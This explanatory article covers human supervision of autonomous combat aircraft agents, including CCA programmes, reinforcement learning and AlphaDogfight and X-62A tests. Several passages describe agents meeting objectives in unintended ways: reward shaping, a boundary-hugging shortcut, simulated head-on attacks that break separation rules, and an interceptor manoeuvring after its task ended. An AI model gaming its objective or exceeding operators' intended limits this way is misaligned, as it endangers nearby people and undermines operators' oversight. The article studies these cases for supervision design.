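# Human command and control of autonomous agentic systems in military aircraft

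## Autonomous combat aircraft and the people who command them

Air forces are now flight-testing uncrewed combat jets whose software receives an objective and works out how to meet it. The US Air Force calls its own type collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). They work with crewed fighters under human direction and carry extra missiles or electronic-warfare equipment. The software's freedom to choose how to act is much of the reason for buying these aircraft, but it also makes them hard to supervise. It is normal for a jet ordered to patrol an area to make a turn that nobody specified, and the person directing it then has seconds to decide whether to let the turn continue. From another cockpit, a sound manoeuvre that the operator did not foresee can look the same as a software fault.

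### Command and control

The software that chose the turn is an agent, which here means software that chooses its own actions to meet an objective within set limits. An agent need not be a language model like those behind chatbots. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out tactics for these aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, he says he wants a language model for a separate job, which is to explain after a flight what the autonomy did at a given moment and why.

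The operator is the person who directs the agent. That person may sit in a fighter, in another aircraft such as a tanker, or at a ground station. The operator gives the agent directives, which are mission-level orders such as "patrol this area", rather than controlling it with a stick or throttle.

Command here means setting the objective, the limits and the authority to act, while control means steering or correcting the aircraft's actions as they happen. Military people usually say "command and control" as a single phrase, and news reports often use "control" for both. For example, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a pilot who sent an uncrewed jet high-level directives and left its software to execute them, which is command under these definitions.

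A flight lead, the pilot in charge of a small formation, both commands and controls a human wingman. The lead commands by briefing the task before takeoff: which piece of sky the wingman covers, how low the fuel may run before turning for home, and who may shoot and under what conditions. In the air, the wingman flies the second jet without the lead saying how steeply to bank. But if the wingman drifts towards the lead's flight path, the lead radios a heading and controls the other aircraft by voice for the few seconds it takes to turn. A lead who had to do this all the time would have little attention left for the enemy.

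The arrangement works because the two pilots share much that the briefing leaves out. Search (2026) points out in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that a lead can count on what a reasonable person would assume, or on what the training school teaches everyone. An operator cannot count on either with an agent. Maj. Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, describes going from control to command with a single keystroke during a flight test, after which he was "something like a dog handler". He calls this position command without control, in which the operator has set the task and remains answerable for it, while the software picks each action.

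How much of a flight agents will control is still an open question. According to Search, an agent could one day run the aircraft from engine start through the mission and back to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers these aircraft, which the Air Force calls "semi-autonomous".

### Two layers of software

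A CCA runs two kinds of software, which different companies may write. Flight autonomy software keeps the aircraft stable and safe and carries out basic or preplanned operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) gives taking off, holding to a flight path and landing as examples. Mission autonomy software turns an order into manoeuvres and sensor use. On a briefing slide, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which manages the service's aircraft purchases, assigns flight autonomy to the airframe manufacturer and mission autonomy to a separate provider.

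An order passes through the mission software and then the flight software. When the operator sends a directive to take off and patrol an area, the mission software interprets it and instructs the flight software to take off. The flight software performs the takeoff, which it can also do by itself at the push of a button. Once the aircraft is airborne, the mission software works out where to fly to cover the area, and the flight software moves the control surfaces to take the aircraft there. Jensen calls the mission layer "essentially the pilot in the seat". Shield AI, which writes such software, claims its product can reroute around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions without human intervention.

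If an operator sees the aircraft make an odd turn, the decision will normally have come from the mission layer. The flight layer will fly a tactically foolish turn as smoothly as a clever one, as long as the aircraft can do so safely, so smooth flying is poor evidence that the agent has interpreted the order correctly.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a technical standard that sits between the layers and is owned by the US government. Every compliant aircraft must carry flight autonomy software, and every compliant mission autonomy package must be able to connect to it through the same interface. The Air Force can therefore buy aircraft from one company and the agent from another, without engineers having to tailor each agent to each airframe. Air Force officials call this "software sold separately". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority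 with CCA contracts* requires continuous compliance from every vendor.

Flight tests in February 2026 first supported the idea on the CCA prototypes. Sidekick, an agent from Collins Aerospace, flew General Atomics' prototype for more than four hours while a human on the ground sent it commands. Hivemind, from Shield AI, flew Anduril's prototype later in the month. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported that on 24 February the Anduril aircraft switched in flight from Hivemind to Anduril's own agent, Lattice. Anduril said that Lattice flew the same test points.

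So one airframe has worked with two agents. There was less evidence at that time that one agent could fly both prototypes. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Hivemind flew the General Atomics aircraft in simulation, because the Air Force had paired his company with Anduril for live flights. Hivemind had, however, flown an older General Atomics jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, and an Airbus helicopter. In Search's wording, the architecture "theoretically" permits agents to move between aircraft of different services and allies.

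Claims about how quickly software can be moved between aircraft also vary. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's public page for the standard, users can swap software between platforms "in hours rather than months". Bradley says integrating Hivemind with a new platform takes weeks. The two claims may refer to different jobs, since moving an agent to an aircraft that engineers have already prepared for it should take less time than integrating it for the first time.

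The Air Force published the standard openly in July 2026. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, officials say that separating mission software from safety-critical systems permits rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness". This claim covers whether the aircraft remains safe to fly, not whether it will behave the same way after an update. An operator could find that a familiar aircraft patrols an area differently from the day before because its agent has changed. Sharing an interface also does not make agents from different vendors equivalent. Jensen noted that the systems under test were neither the same nor completely equal.

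### The American programme in December 2026

In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes for Increment 1, the first batch of CCAs. General Atomics has made military drones for three decades, including the MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew flies remotely over a data link. Its prototype, the YFQ-42A, derives from an earlier experimental jet. Anduril is a much younger firm, and its YFQ-44A derives from the Fury, which was first designed to stand in for enemy fighters in training. General Atomics' *U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) explains that Y marks a prototype, F a fighter and Q an uncrewed aircraft. Production aircraft drop the Y, so the same design can appear as the YFQ-42A or the FQ-42A.

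| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | General Atomics | Anduril |
| First flight of prototype | 27 August 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| First mission autonomy software in the Air Force's February 2026 tests | Sidekick (Collins Aerospace) | Hivemind (Shield AI) |
| Missile carriage | Internal bay | External |
| First live-fire test | November 2026 | July 2026 |

Both live-fire tests used simulated targets. The General Atomics aircraft released an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Earlier flights with inert missiles had checked its handling, its data link to the weapon and how precisely it executed the operator's commands, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Both designs were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

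On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for both aircraft, although it had been widely expected to choose between the prototypes. The competition continues for their software. Six companies hold places in a six-year pool from which the service can license mission autonomy software, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won funding for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to pick a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027. A vendor receives the full licence fee only if its software provides a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback.

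In June, the Air Force planned to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September, it had raised its goal to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). If it only meets the June goal by 2030, it will need about 350 more aircraft in roughly two years. These are plans, and not all of the money is in place. General Atomics is partly funding production itself while government funding plans mature, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

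No CCA had entered operational service by December 2026. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, writes that this should happen around the end of the decade and that F-22 pilots will be the first to direct the aircraft from the air. Pilots of the F-35 and the F-47, a crewed fighter still in development, are to follow. Until then, much of the practical learning falls to Jensen's unit, whose members work with the aircraft as operators would rather than as test engineers. Early in 2026, Jensen compared the software to a student pilot who must first show that it can stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. The manufacturers and software firms have since announced more ambitious flights. According to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, Shield AI says that Hivemind has flown several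 CCAs in formation and carried out joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

The US Navy and Marine Corps have their own CCA programmes and are working with the Air Force on a common way to direct the aircraft, so that an operator in one service could hand control of a drone to an operator in another. Abroad, comparable aircraft include Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia and the Kızılelma and Anka-3 in Turkey. General Atomics has announced plans to build variants of its CCA in Germany, according to Indian Defense News.

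### Greg Search

Few people have directed one of these aircraft in flight and written publicly about it. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. He was previously an evaluator pilot on the MQ-9, an uncrewed aircraft flown in the older way, and a fellow at the artificial intelligence unit the Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He graduated from the Air Force Academy, Stanford University and the Air Force's test pilot school, and is now a staff officer at Air Combat Command headquarters. His essay, published on 1 September 2026 in the online national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, gives his own views, not the Air Force's.

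Search says that an agent's action can be unexpected and still correct, so operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits instead of assuming a malfunction. He wants the Air Force to teach that judgement through an "agent manual", a single handbook for all aircraft types on how to supervise agents.

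## How an agent differs from an autopilot, a missile and a remotely piloted aircraft

Search's proposal rests on the claim that engineers build agents to find workable solutions the operator may not anticipate, and that this sets agents apart from autopilots, missiles and remotely piloted aircraft. The older systems also surprise people occasionally, but that is not why people buy them. Existing procedures are based on the assumption that a machine should not make movements nobody programmed.

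On a panel in February 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey asked why CCAs should be so different from the drones the Air Force has flown for decades. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter and advanced aircraft purchases, answered that someone is always on the stick and throttle of a Predator or Reaper. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flies between waypoints that people set. A CCA has to carry out tactics during an engagement. Cropsey replied that he had delegated only flying the plane, following the route and landing to the Global Hawk, and that the service was delegating far more to CCAs (Air & Space Forces Association, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, 2026).

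| | Autopilot | Guided missile | Remotely piloted aircraft | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the human specifies | Altitude, heading, speed or route | The target and the moment of launch | Stick and throttle inputs | An objective and limits |
| What the machine chooses | Control movements that hold those values | Steering that leads to the target | Small corrections for stability, and a preset routine if the link fails | Where to fly, which manoeuvres to make and how to use the sensors |
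| When the human can intervene | At any time, by disconnecting it | Before launch, and afterwards only if the missile has a data link | Continuously, while the link holds | By new directive or override, while the link holds |
| What counts as a malfunction | A departure from the selected values | A miss, or a hit on something else | A movement that the crew did not command | A broken limit, or an action that does not serve the objective |

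A crew using an autopilot can compare what the aircraft is doing with the numbers they selected, but an agent's operator can compare it only with an objective. To judge whether a turn serves that objective, the operator has to know something about the situation that led to the turn, and may not have the same sensor picture as the aircraft.

Plans for these systems still leave the largest decisions to people. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes a scheme from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a human may set the overall strategy, select targets and choose the weapon. The software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. This way, unexpected behaviour should mostly affect how the aircraft flies rather than whom it attacks.

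### How software reaches an action nobody wrote down

The simplest way to automate a fighter is to write down what it should do. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did this when it built practice opponents for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between dogfighting programs that ended in 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a basic opponent that followed a handful of rules. For example, it flew straight at the target at full speed if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose. A more capable scripted opponent classified the state of the fight and then selected a response. When an enemy closed in from behind, it could slow down sharply so that the enemy flew past. Because a person wrote each response, a programmer can find the line of code that produced it.

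For a planner, by contrast, programmers supply a model of how the aircraft moves, a set of possible moves and a rule for scoring outcomes. Before acting, the software tries many sequences of moves in the model and scores the outcome of each. It flies the first part of the best sequence, then repeats the process with fresh sensor data. No one writes the chosen route in advance. Planning is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, note that many earlier air-combat methods simplified the algorithm or the simulated world to get an answer in reasonable time.

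Reinforcement learning moves most of that work to before the flight. The product is a policy, a function that takes in the current situation and returns an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here π is a policy and π* is the best one. The reward r_t is the points earned at step t, and the sum adds these points over a flight of T steps. 𝔼 means the average over many flights, since the same policy can meet different opponents and starting positions. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less.

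At first the policy flies badly. Over many simulated flights, the training program adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make actions that tended to precede high totals more likely. Developers can then freeze the policy, as the AlphaDogfight rules required during matches. In flight, a frozen policy only calculates actions from the latest data, many times a second, without looking up rules or needing to compare alternative plans.

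Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, added a bonus for varied actions to this objective so that the software would explore more during training. Their flying policies issued commands 50 times per simulated second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a point one second away was worth about 60% of an immediate point, and a point ten seconds away less than 1%. A higher-level policy selected one of these flying policies ten times a second.

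Training gives no weight to something people care about unless it affects the reward. The agent also has to receive rewards often enough to learn from them. The competition awarded points only for damage, and an untrained agent might never inflict any, so Lockheed's engineers added smaller rewards for getting into a good position, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend.

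Changing a single reward term changed how Lockheed's policies attacked. One policy earned points for aiming at the opponent from behind, the classic position of advantage. For two "shooter" policies, the engineers replaced this term with one that depended only on how directly the aircraft was pointing at the opponent. When two jets fly nose to nose, the first policy's term is about −1, its worst possible value, while the shooters' term is 0, its best. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, although the engineers had not programmed them to do so.

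### What is known about the CCA software

Air Force accounts of the CCA describe what its agents do in more detail than how they do it. Helfrich speaks of tactics and a "playbook", with the human pilot as a coach who calls the plays. This could describe either scripted behaviours or learned ones that the pilot selects by name. Search describes an agent's behaviour as the output of a trained model and says that agents may not follow pre-coded scripts, which suggests machine learning. The two descriptions are compatible because one package can mix methods. Neither officer names an algorithm, gives a reward function or says how much of the behaviour is scripted.

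Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flies on Anduril's CCA, also supplied software for AI agents flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which DARPA tested machine learning. This does not show that Hivemind uses the same methods on the CCA. Moscioni writes that large language models are helping to drive the development of CCAs, but supports this with general surveys of language models rather than documents about the aircraft.

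Helfrich's office ran the software for the CCA flights of February 2026 thousands of times in simulation, and he said that in the air it did what the team expected. This is good evidence that the software is predictable, but hardly evidence that the agents find solutions nobody foresaw. The public evidence for that comes mostly from research programmes.

### The closed corner

In Search's example of an unforeseen solution, an agent is flying a routine combat patrol when one corner of its area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought. The agent may cut across the area instead of flying along the boundary, because this covers more ground.

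A simple reward shows why the shortcut scores well. Suppose the area is a square 40 km on each side, and the agent earns one point for each square kilometre of open area its sensor sees for the first time. The sensor reaches 5 km to either side of the aircraft. A 10 km square in the north-east corner closes while the agent is at the middle of the north side, heading for the middle of the east side.

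Following the new edge around the closed corner takes 40 km of flying. Half of the sensor's view falls outside the open area and earns no points, so the agent collects at most 5 points per kilometre, or 200 in total. A straight line between the same two places is 28 km long and runs through the interior, where both sides of the view count. It earns about 230 points, even after subtracting the parts of the view that fall outside. A planner or a trained policy with this reward would therefore tend to take the shortcut. The line touches the closed corner at one point but does not enter it, so the route technically complies with the limit.

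The operator may still have wanted something else. The straight route leaves a triangle of about 4 square kilometres unseen at each place where the new edge meets the old one. If the patrol was meant to catch aircraft crossing the boundary, these are bad places to leave unwatched. If the corner closed because of friendly traffic or an enemy missile battery, the operator probably wanted the aircraft to stay well clear of it, but the shortcut passes right by its tip. Engineers could subtract points for time spent near closed airspace, but they can only do this for preferences that somebody has thought to write down.

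An odd route could also result from a gap in the agent's training. *Search* notes that an agent trained in rectangular areas may struggle with other shapes, and closing a corner of a rectangular area makes it L-shaped.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ran from autumn 2019 to August 2020. Their agents flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights. There was no trigger to pull. An agent inflicted damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

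$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

so an aircraft did full damage at 500 feet and half as much at 1,750 feet. An agent also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet.

Heron Systems, a small American company, won with an agent called Falco. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reported that Falco trained for about five weeks by fighting billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. In the final, it beat Lockheed's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an F-16 instructor pilot, identified only by the call sign Banger, and won all five fights.

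DeMay and colleagues attribute the success of Heron's software to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Against other agents, the software immediately turned towards its opponent and flew straight at it while firing. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

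American fighter pilots are not allowed to do this in training. They must stay at least 500 feet apart, and the rules restrict shots from near the opponent's nose. The simulation had neither limit, and Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them in the fights against Banger. But Banger said that years of following training rules had made him uncomfortable with positions where he might hit something, and that the AI exploited this.

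The software met its stated objective in a way that people would normally forbid. Whether that is a defect depends on the setting. The training limits would not apply in real combat, and Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that head-on shot at an enemy. The same agent would be dangerous in an exercise with friendly pilots.

In earlier trials, Heron's agents had also dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations. The team worked on this fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit in the last fight, when Banger flew low to exploit the old weakness.

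The 5–0 score is weaker evidence about real combat than it looks. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move. The trials included no missiles or other aircraft. They are still good evidence for the narrower claim that training can produce effective tactics that its designers never wrote.

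### AI flights on the X-62A

DARPA then moved from simulated F-16s to the X-62A, which software can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range in some flights and practised dogfighting in others. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

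By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 such flights, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes the first dogfights against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, a far wider margin than in Heron's simulated attacks. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these fights.

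Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the earlier simulator agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules. Officials refused to tell the outlet how often the AI had won in the air, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agents fought. The officials said the purpose of the flights was to show that they could test such agents safely, and the flights do support that claim.

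In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while AI piloted it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how test pilots deliberately pushed against the limits of a separate safety monitor on the same aircraft that September. The X-62A's AI work still left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the omissions.

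### Have Remy

Have Remy, a later project on the X-62A, came closer to the kind of surprise that Search describes. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin during 2025 to train agents that evade missiles. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes Lockheed executive OJ Sanchez as saying that a missile warning came in, the pilot did nothing, and the aircraft responded in "a tactically appropriate way".

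According to Aerospace America, Lockheed first built dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The idea was that an agent that had coped with many slightly inaccurate simulations would also cope with real flight. The best agents moved up to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew in about six live flights.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes flight tests in which an agent tried to evade a simulated missile. A crew took off by hand, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until the jet dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over. The paper reports more than 100 test points.

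Most of the evasions looked familiar. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, saw the aircraft roll upside down and pull, or weave from side to side, as he expected. At other times he did not recognise the technique. 1st Lt. James Wang remembered an "extremely nauseating" flight in which the agent turned left in a strange way, by banking right and pushing the stick forward. This lifts the crew out of their seats, so a pilot would normally bank left and pull back instead.

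A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) would have no crew on board, so the objection that a manoeuvre makes people sick may not matter there, even if it seems decisive in a crewed jet. But the manoeuvre could still have been a poor one. Aerospace America does not report the number of hits and misses, and in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have saved the aircraft. The participants were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and they agreed that it did. Their accounts do not establish whether the unfamiliar evasions worked better than the textbook ones.

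### An interceptor that kept going

In a smaller experiment, a trained agent sometimes manoeuvred aggressively after it had achieved its objective. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy trained to steer an aircraft into a target. In simulation, each run ended when the interceptor reached the target. The six real flights used a stationary virtual target, which the aircraft could pass through, and the policy remained in control afterwards. In three of the six, the interceptor then made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

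The interception had succeeded, and nobody had asked for the second attempt. Training had never covered the moments after an interception, so the policy was flying outside its operating conditions, the range of situations for which engineers had trained and tested it. For that reason, the second attempt was not cheating, in the sense of software exploiting a loophole in its reward. Six flights are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a hard turn just after a task is complete could be dangerous with a crewed fighter close by.

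### How sharp the difference is

Neither surprising behavior nor the ability to choose between targets is enough to distinguish agents from older machines. A pilot who has lost track of which autopilot mode is active may be surprised when the aircraft climbs instead of leveling off. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, choose which radar to attack on their own.

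One argument for separating agents from earlier automation is that the earlier systems' actions can be traced to written rules. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News that the military had previously used autonomy for predictable parts of flight with known rules, such as pulling an F-35 away from the ground when it is about to crash. The pull-up may startle a pilot, but an engineer can find the condition that triggered it and explain it in one sentence of a manual. A turn chosen by one of Lockheed's dogfighting policies can't be explained this way. Each policy contained a layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, and the cause of any particular turn is spread across the connections between them.

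The reply is sound, but it helps engineers more than it helps operators. A pilot with seconds to react cannot read the autopilot's code. Engineers can also investigate trained agents after the event. Helfrich's office has a simulator that displays an agent's commands and the inputs that led to them, and pilots use it for debriefs. Lockheed says it recreated the X-62A's behaviour in simulation and tested corrections within hours. Such a replay explains one action, but engineers may not be able to predict from it what the agent will do in a slightly different situation.

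Even an exact replay can be hard to produce. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around 0.000001 on different graphics processors. Over thousands of decisions, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

The planner is hard to classify under any sharp division, because people write all of its rules and it can still produce a route that none of them foresaw. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a continuum, on which a system ranks higher the more it pursues goals without step-by-step instructions, acts without a human intermediary and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. The paper points out that testers have never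 needed a list of every possible behaviour, but they do need the range to be limited enough for a sample to represent the whole. The study excludes rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so its detailed findings may not apply to every aircraft agent.

An aircraft's label is a poor guide to where it falls on this continuum. Moscioni quotes a researcher who said in 2009 that the Reaper was so full of AI that it could make decisions on its own, but Helfrich uses it as his example of an aircraft that a person flies all the time. The Navy's experimental X-47B could take off from a carrier, refuel in the air and land with only occasional mouse clicks from an operator, years before anyone flew a CCA.

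The same CCA can move along the continuum during one flight. While it follows a preplanned route home, an unexplained turn is probably a fault, and the operator can treat it as an autopilot failure. During an open-ended patrol, the software can carry out the directive in many acceptable ways, and an operator who cancelled every unfamiliar turn would be using the agent as an autopilot.

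## Giving orders, and how many aircraft one person can supervise

An operator who lets an aircraft continue an unfamiliar turn is trusting that the agent received the right order and understood it as intended. Checking this takes time, and each additional aircraft takes more of the operator's time. The number of aircraft one person can supervise, known as fan-out, therefore depends on how orders reach the agent, how long the agent can work alone, and what else the operator has to do.

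### The path of an order

Search describes the agent's task the first time the autonomy software flew on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area marked on a map, and decide which way to turn to stay there. Suppose a fighter pilot gives the same directive.

The pilot marks the area on a screen and enters the altitude and speed. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger drone. The orders went through GRACE, a computer module meant to make it easier to add software to the F-22, and then over a data link to the drone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

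An order the pilot enters on the screen becomes a message with a fixed set of fields. Air Force research software for coordinating several drones works this way, although it is not the CCA's software. In *Project for multi-UAV cooperative decision making*, an order to watch a road, a coast or a perimeter is sent as a "line search task" message. A written description lists each message's data fields, their units and the default values used when nobody enters anything else.

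Fixed fields stop one program from reading feet as metres, but they can't express everything the pilot intends. If the pilot leaves a field blank and it has a default, the pilot still orders whatever value a programmer chose months earlier. There may also be no field for the reason behind an order, such as patrolling an area because a tanker is refuelling nearby.

The radio link adds delay, and jamming or poor reception can cut messages off. A jet at 900 km/h covers 250 metres every second. If the link takes one second each way, and the pilot needs eight seconds to notice a wrong turn and send a correction, the aircraft flies 2.5 km before the correction arrives. Search points out that a busy operator causes the same trouble as a bad link, because the agent receives its orders late in both cases.

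A lost message can make a working agent look broken. Suppose the pilot moves the patrol area north, then moves it south, and the second message never arrives. The aircraft flies north, as the last order it received requires, while the pilot sees it going the wrong way. Numbered messages and automatic receipts would reveal that a message was lost. If the link stays down, the aircraft has to fall back on behaviour that people chose beforehand.

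Once the aircraft receives the message, the mission software has to interpret it. An order to stay inside an area could mean that the aircraft must never cross the boundary, or only that it must return immediately if a wide turn takes it outside. A 30-minute patrol could begin when the order arrives or when the aircraft reaches the area. The software will use one interpretation of each instruction, whether or not the operator knows which. It then selects a turn, and the flight software carries it out.

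The aircraft's status report travels back by the same route. A tick on the pilot's screen could mean that the message arrived, that the agent accepted the task, that it has started or that it has finished. A pilot who mistakes arrival for acceptance may look away from an aircraft that isn't carrying out the order. The position on the screen is also slightly old. If the link has a one-second delay, the aircraft is already 250 metres further on.

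A human wingman who reads back an instruction can also ask what the lead meant, whereas an automatic receipt confirms only that the data arrived intact. Before carrying out an order, an autonomous aircraft could send the pilot its planned route to review, perhaps with the reasons for it. This would catch many misunderstandings, but the pilot would have to spend more time on each order.

### Who has directed what in flight

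Since 2024, companies and the Air Force have used this chain in several flight tests. The most important differences between the tests are where the operator sat and how much of the fight was simulated.

| Test | Who gave the orders | What they ordered | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two L-29 jets, 2024 | A battle manager riding in an L-39 jet, with a touchscreen | Which targets to attack | Enemy jets, mission systems and weapons |
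| MQ-20, October 2025 | An F-22 pilot with a tablet | In-flight directions | The MQ-20 stood in for a CCA |
| MQ-20, February 2026 | An F-22 pilot, through software on the fighter | Patrols, new waypoints and attacks on threats | The threats; the MQ-20 again stood in for a CCA |
| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | An operator at a ground console | Mission-level commands | No simulated combat reported |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | High-level tactical directives | The combat tasks |

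Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, ran the L-29 test with the University of Iowa. The L-29 and L-39 are old Czech-built training jets, and the L-29s stood in for drones. According to TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*, the battle manager assigned targets, and the two jets then worked together to defeat two mock enemies. The AI sent commands directly to the jets' autopilots. Lockheed had run two similar tests before, but without a person overseeing the AI in real time.

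This is the only test in the table in which one person directed more than one aircraft. That person, the battle manager, had an easier job than a fighter pilot would have, because the battle manager could look at the touchscreen while the L-39's pilot flew the plane.

The F-22 tests gave the job of directing drones to the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the first test took place on 21 October 2025 over the Air Force's range in Nevada. General Atomics paid for the flight, and Lockheed Martin and the radio maker L3Harris worked on it. Lockheed Martin (2025) presented the result as a breakthrough in which single-seat aircraft direct drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". The flight shows that an F-22 pilot could send directions to a drone, but not how simple the interface would seem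 in a fight, and Lockheed Martin has an interest in presenting it as simple.

In February 2026 an F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again, this time at Edwards Air Force Base in California. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that government autonomy software ran on the fighter, replacing the tablet used earlier. The pilot could order a combat air patrol, change the drone's waypoints or send it against simulated threats. The president of General Atomics' aircraft business said the drone also used its own sensors to make independent decisions.

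The YFQ-42A made its flight of more than four hours with Sidekick in the same month. The autonomy was switched on from a ground station console, according to Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Military Times (2026) describes the flight as validating reliable data exchange, which is useful evidence about the link and the interface between the two layers of software. The flight would be better evidence about supervision if the company had also reported how many commands the operator sent, since five commands in four hours would be very different from five hundred.

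Less is public about a Navy test with the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone that the service normally uses for air defence practice. Army Recognition lists a BQM-177 among the aircraft on which Shield AI has demonstrated autonomy that follows the government's interface standard. The listing shows that the software can work with the airframe, but not how a person directed the aircraft.

The October 2026 flight was the first in which a fighter pilot directed a real CCA prototype. Crewed fighters had flown next to both designs during the summer without controlling them. The Air Force's release described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who was "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The aircraft's software turned the directives into what the service called dynamic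 manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

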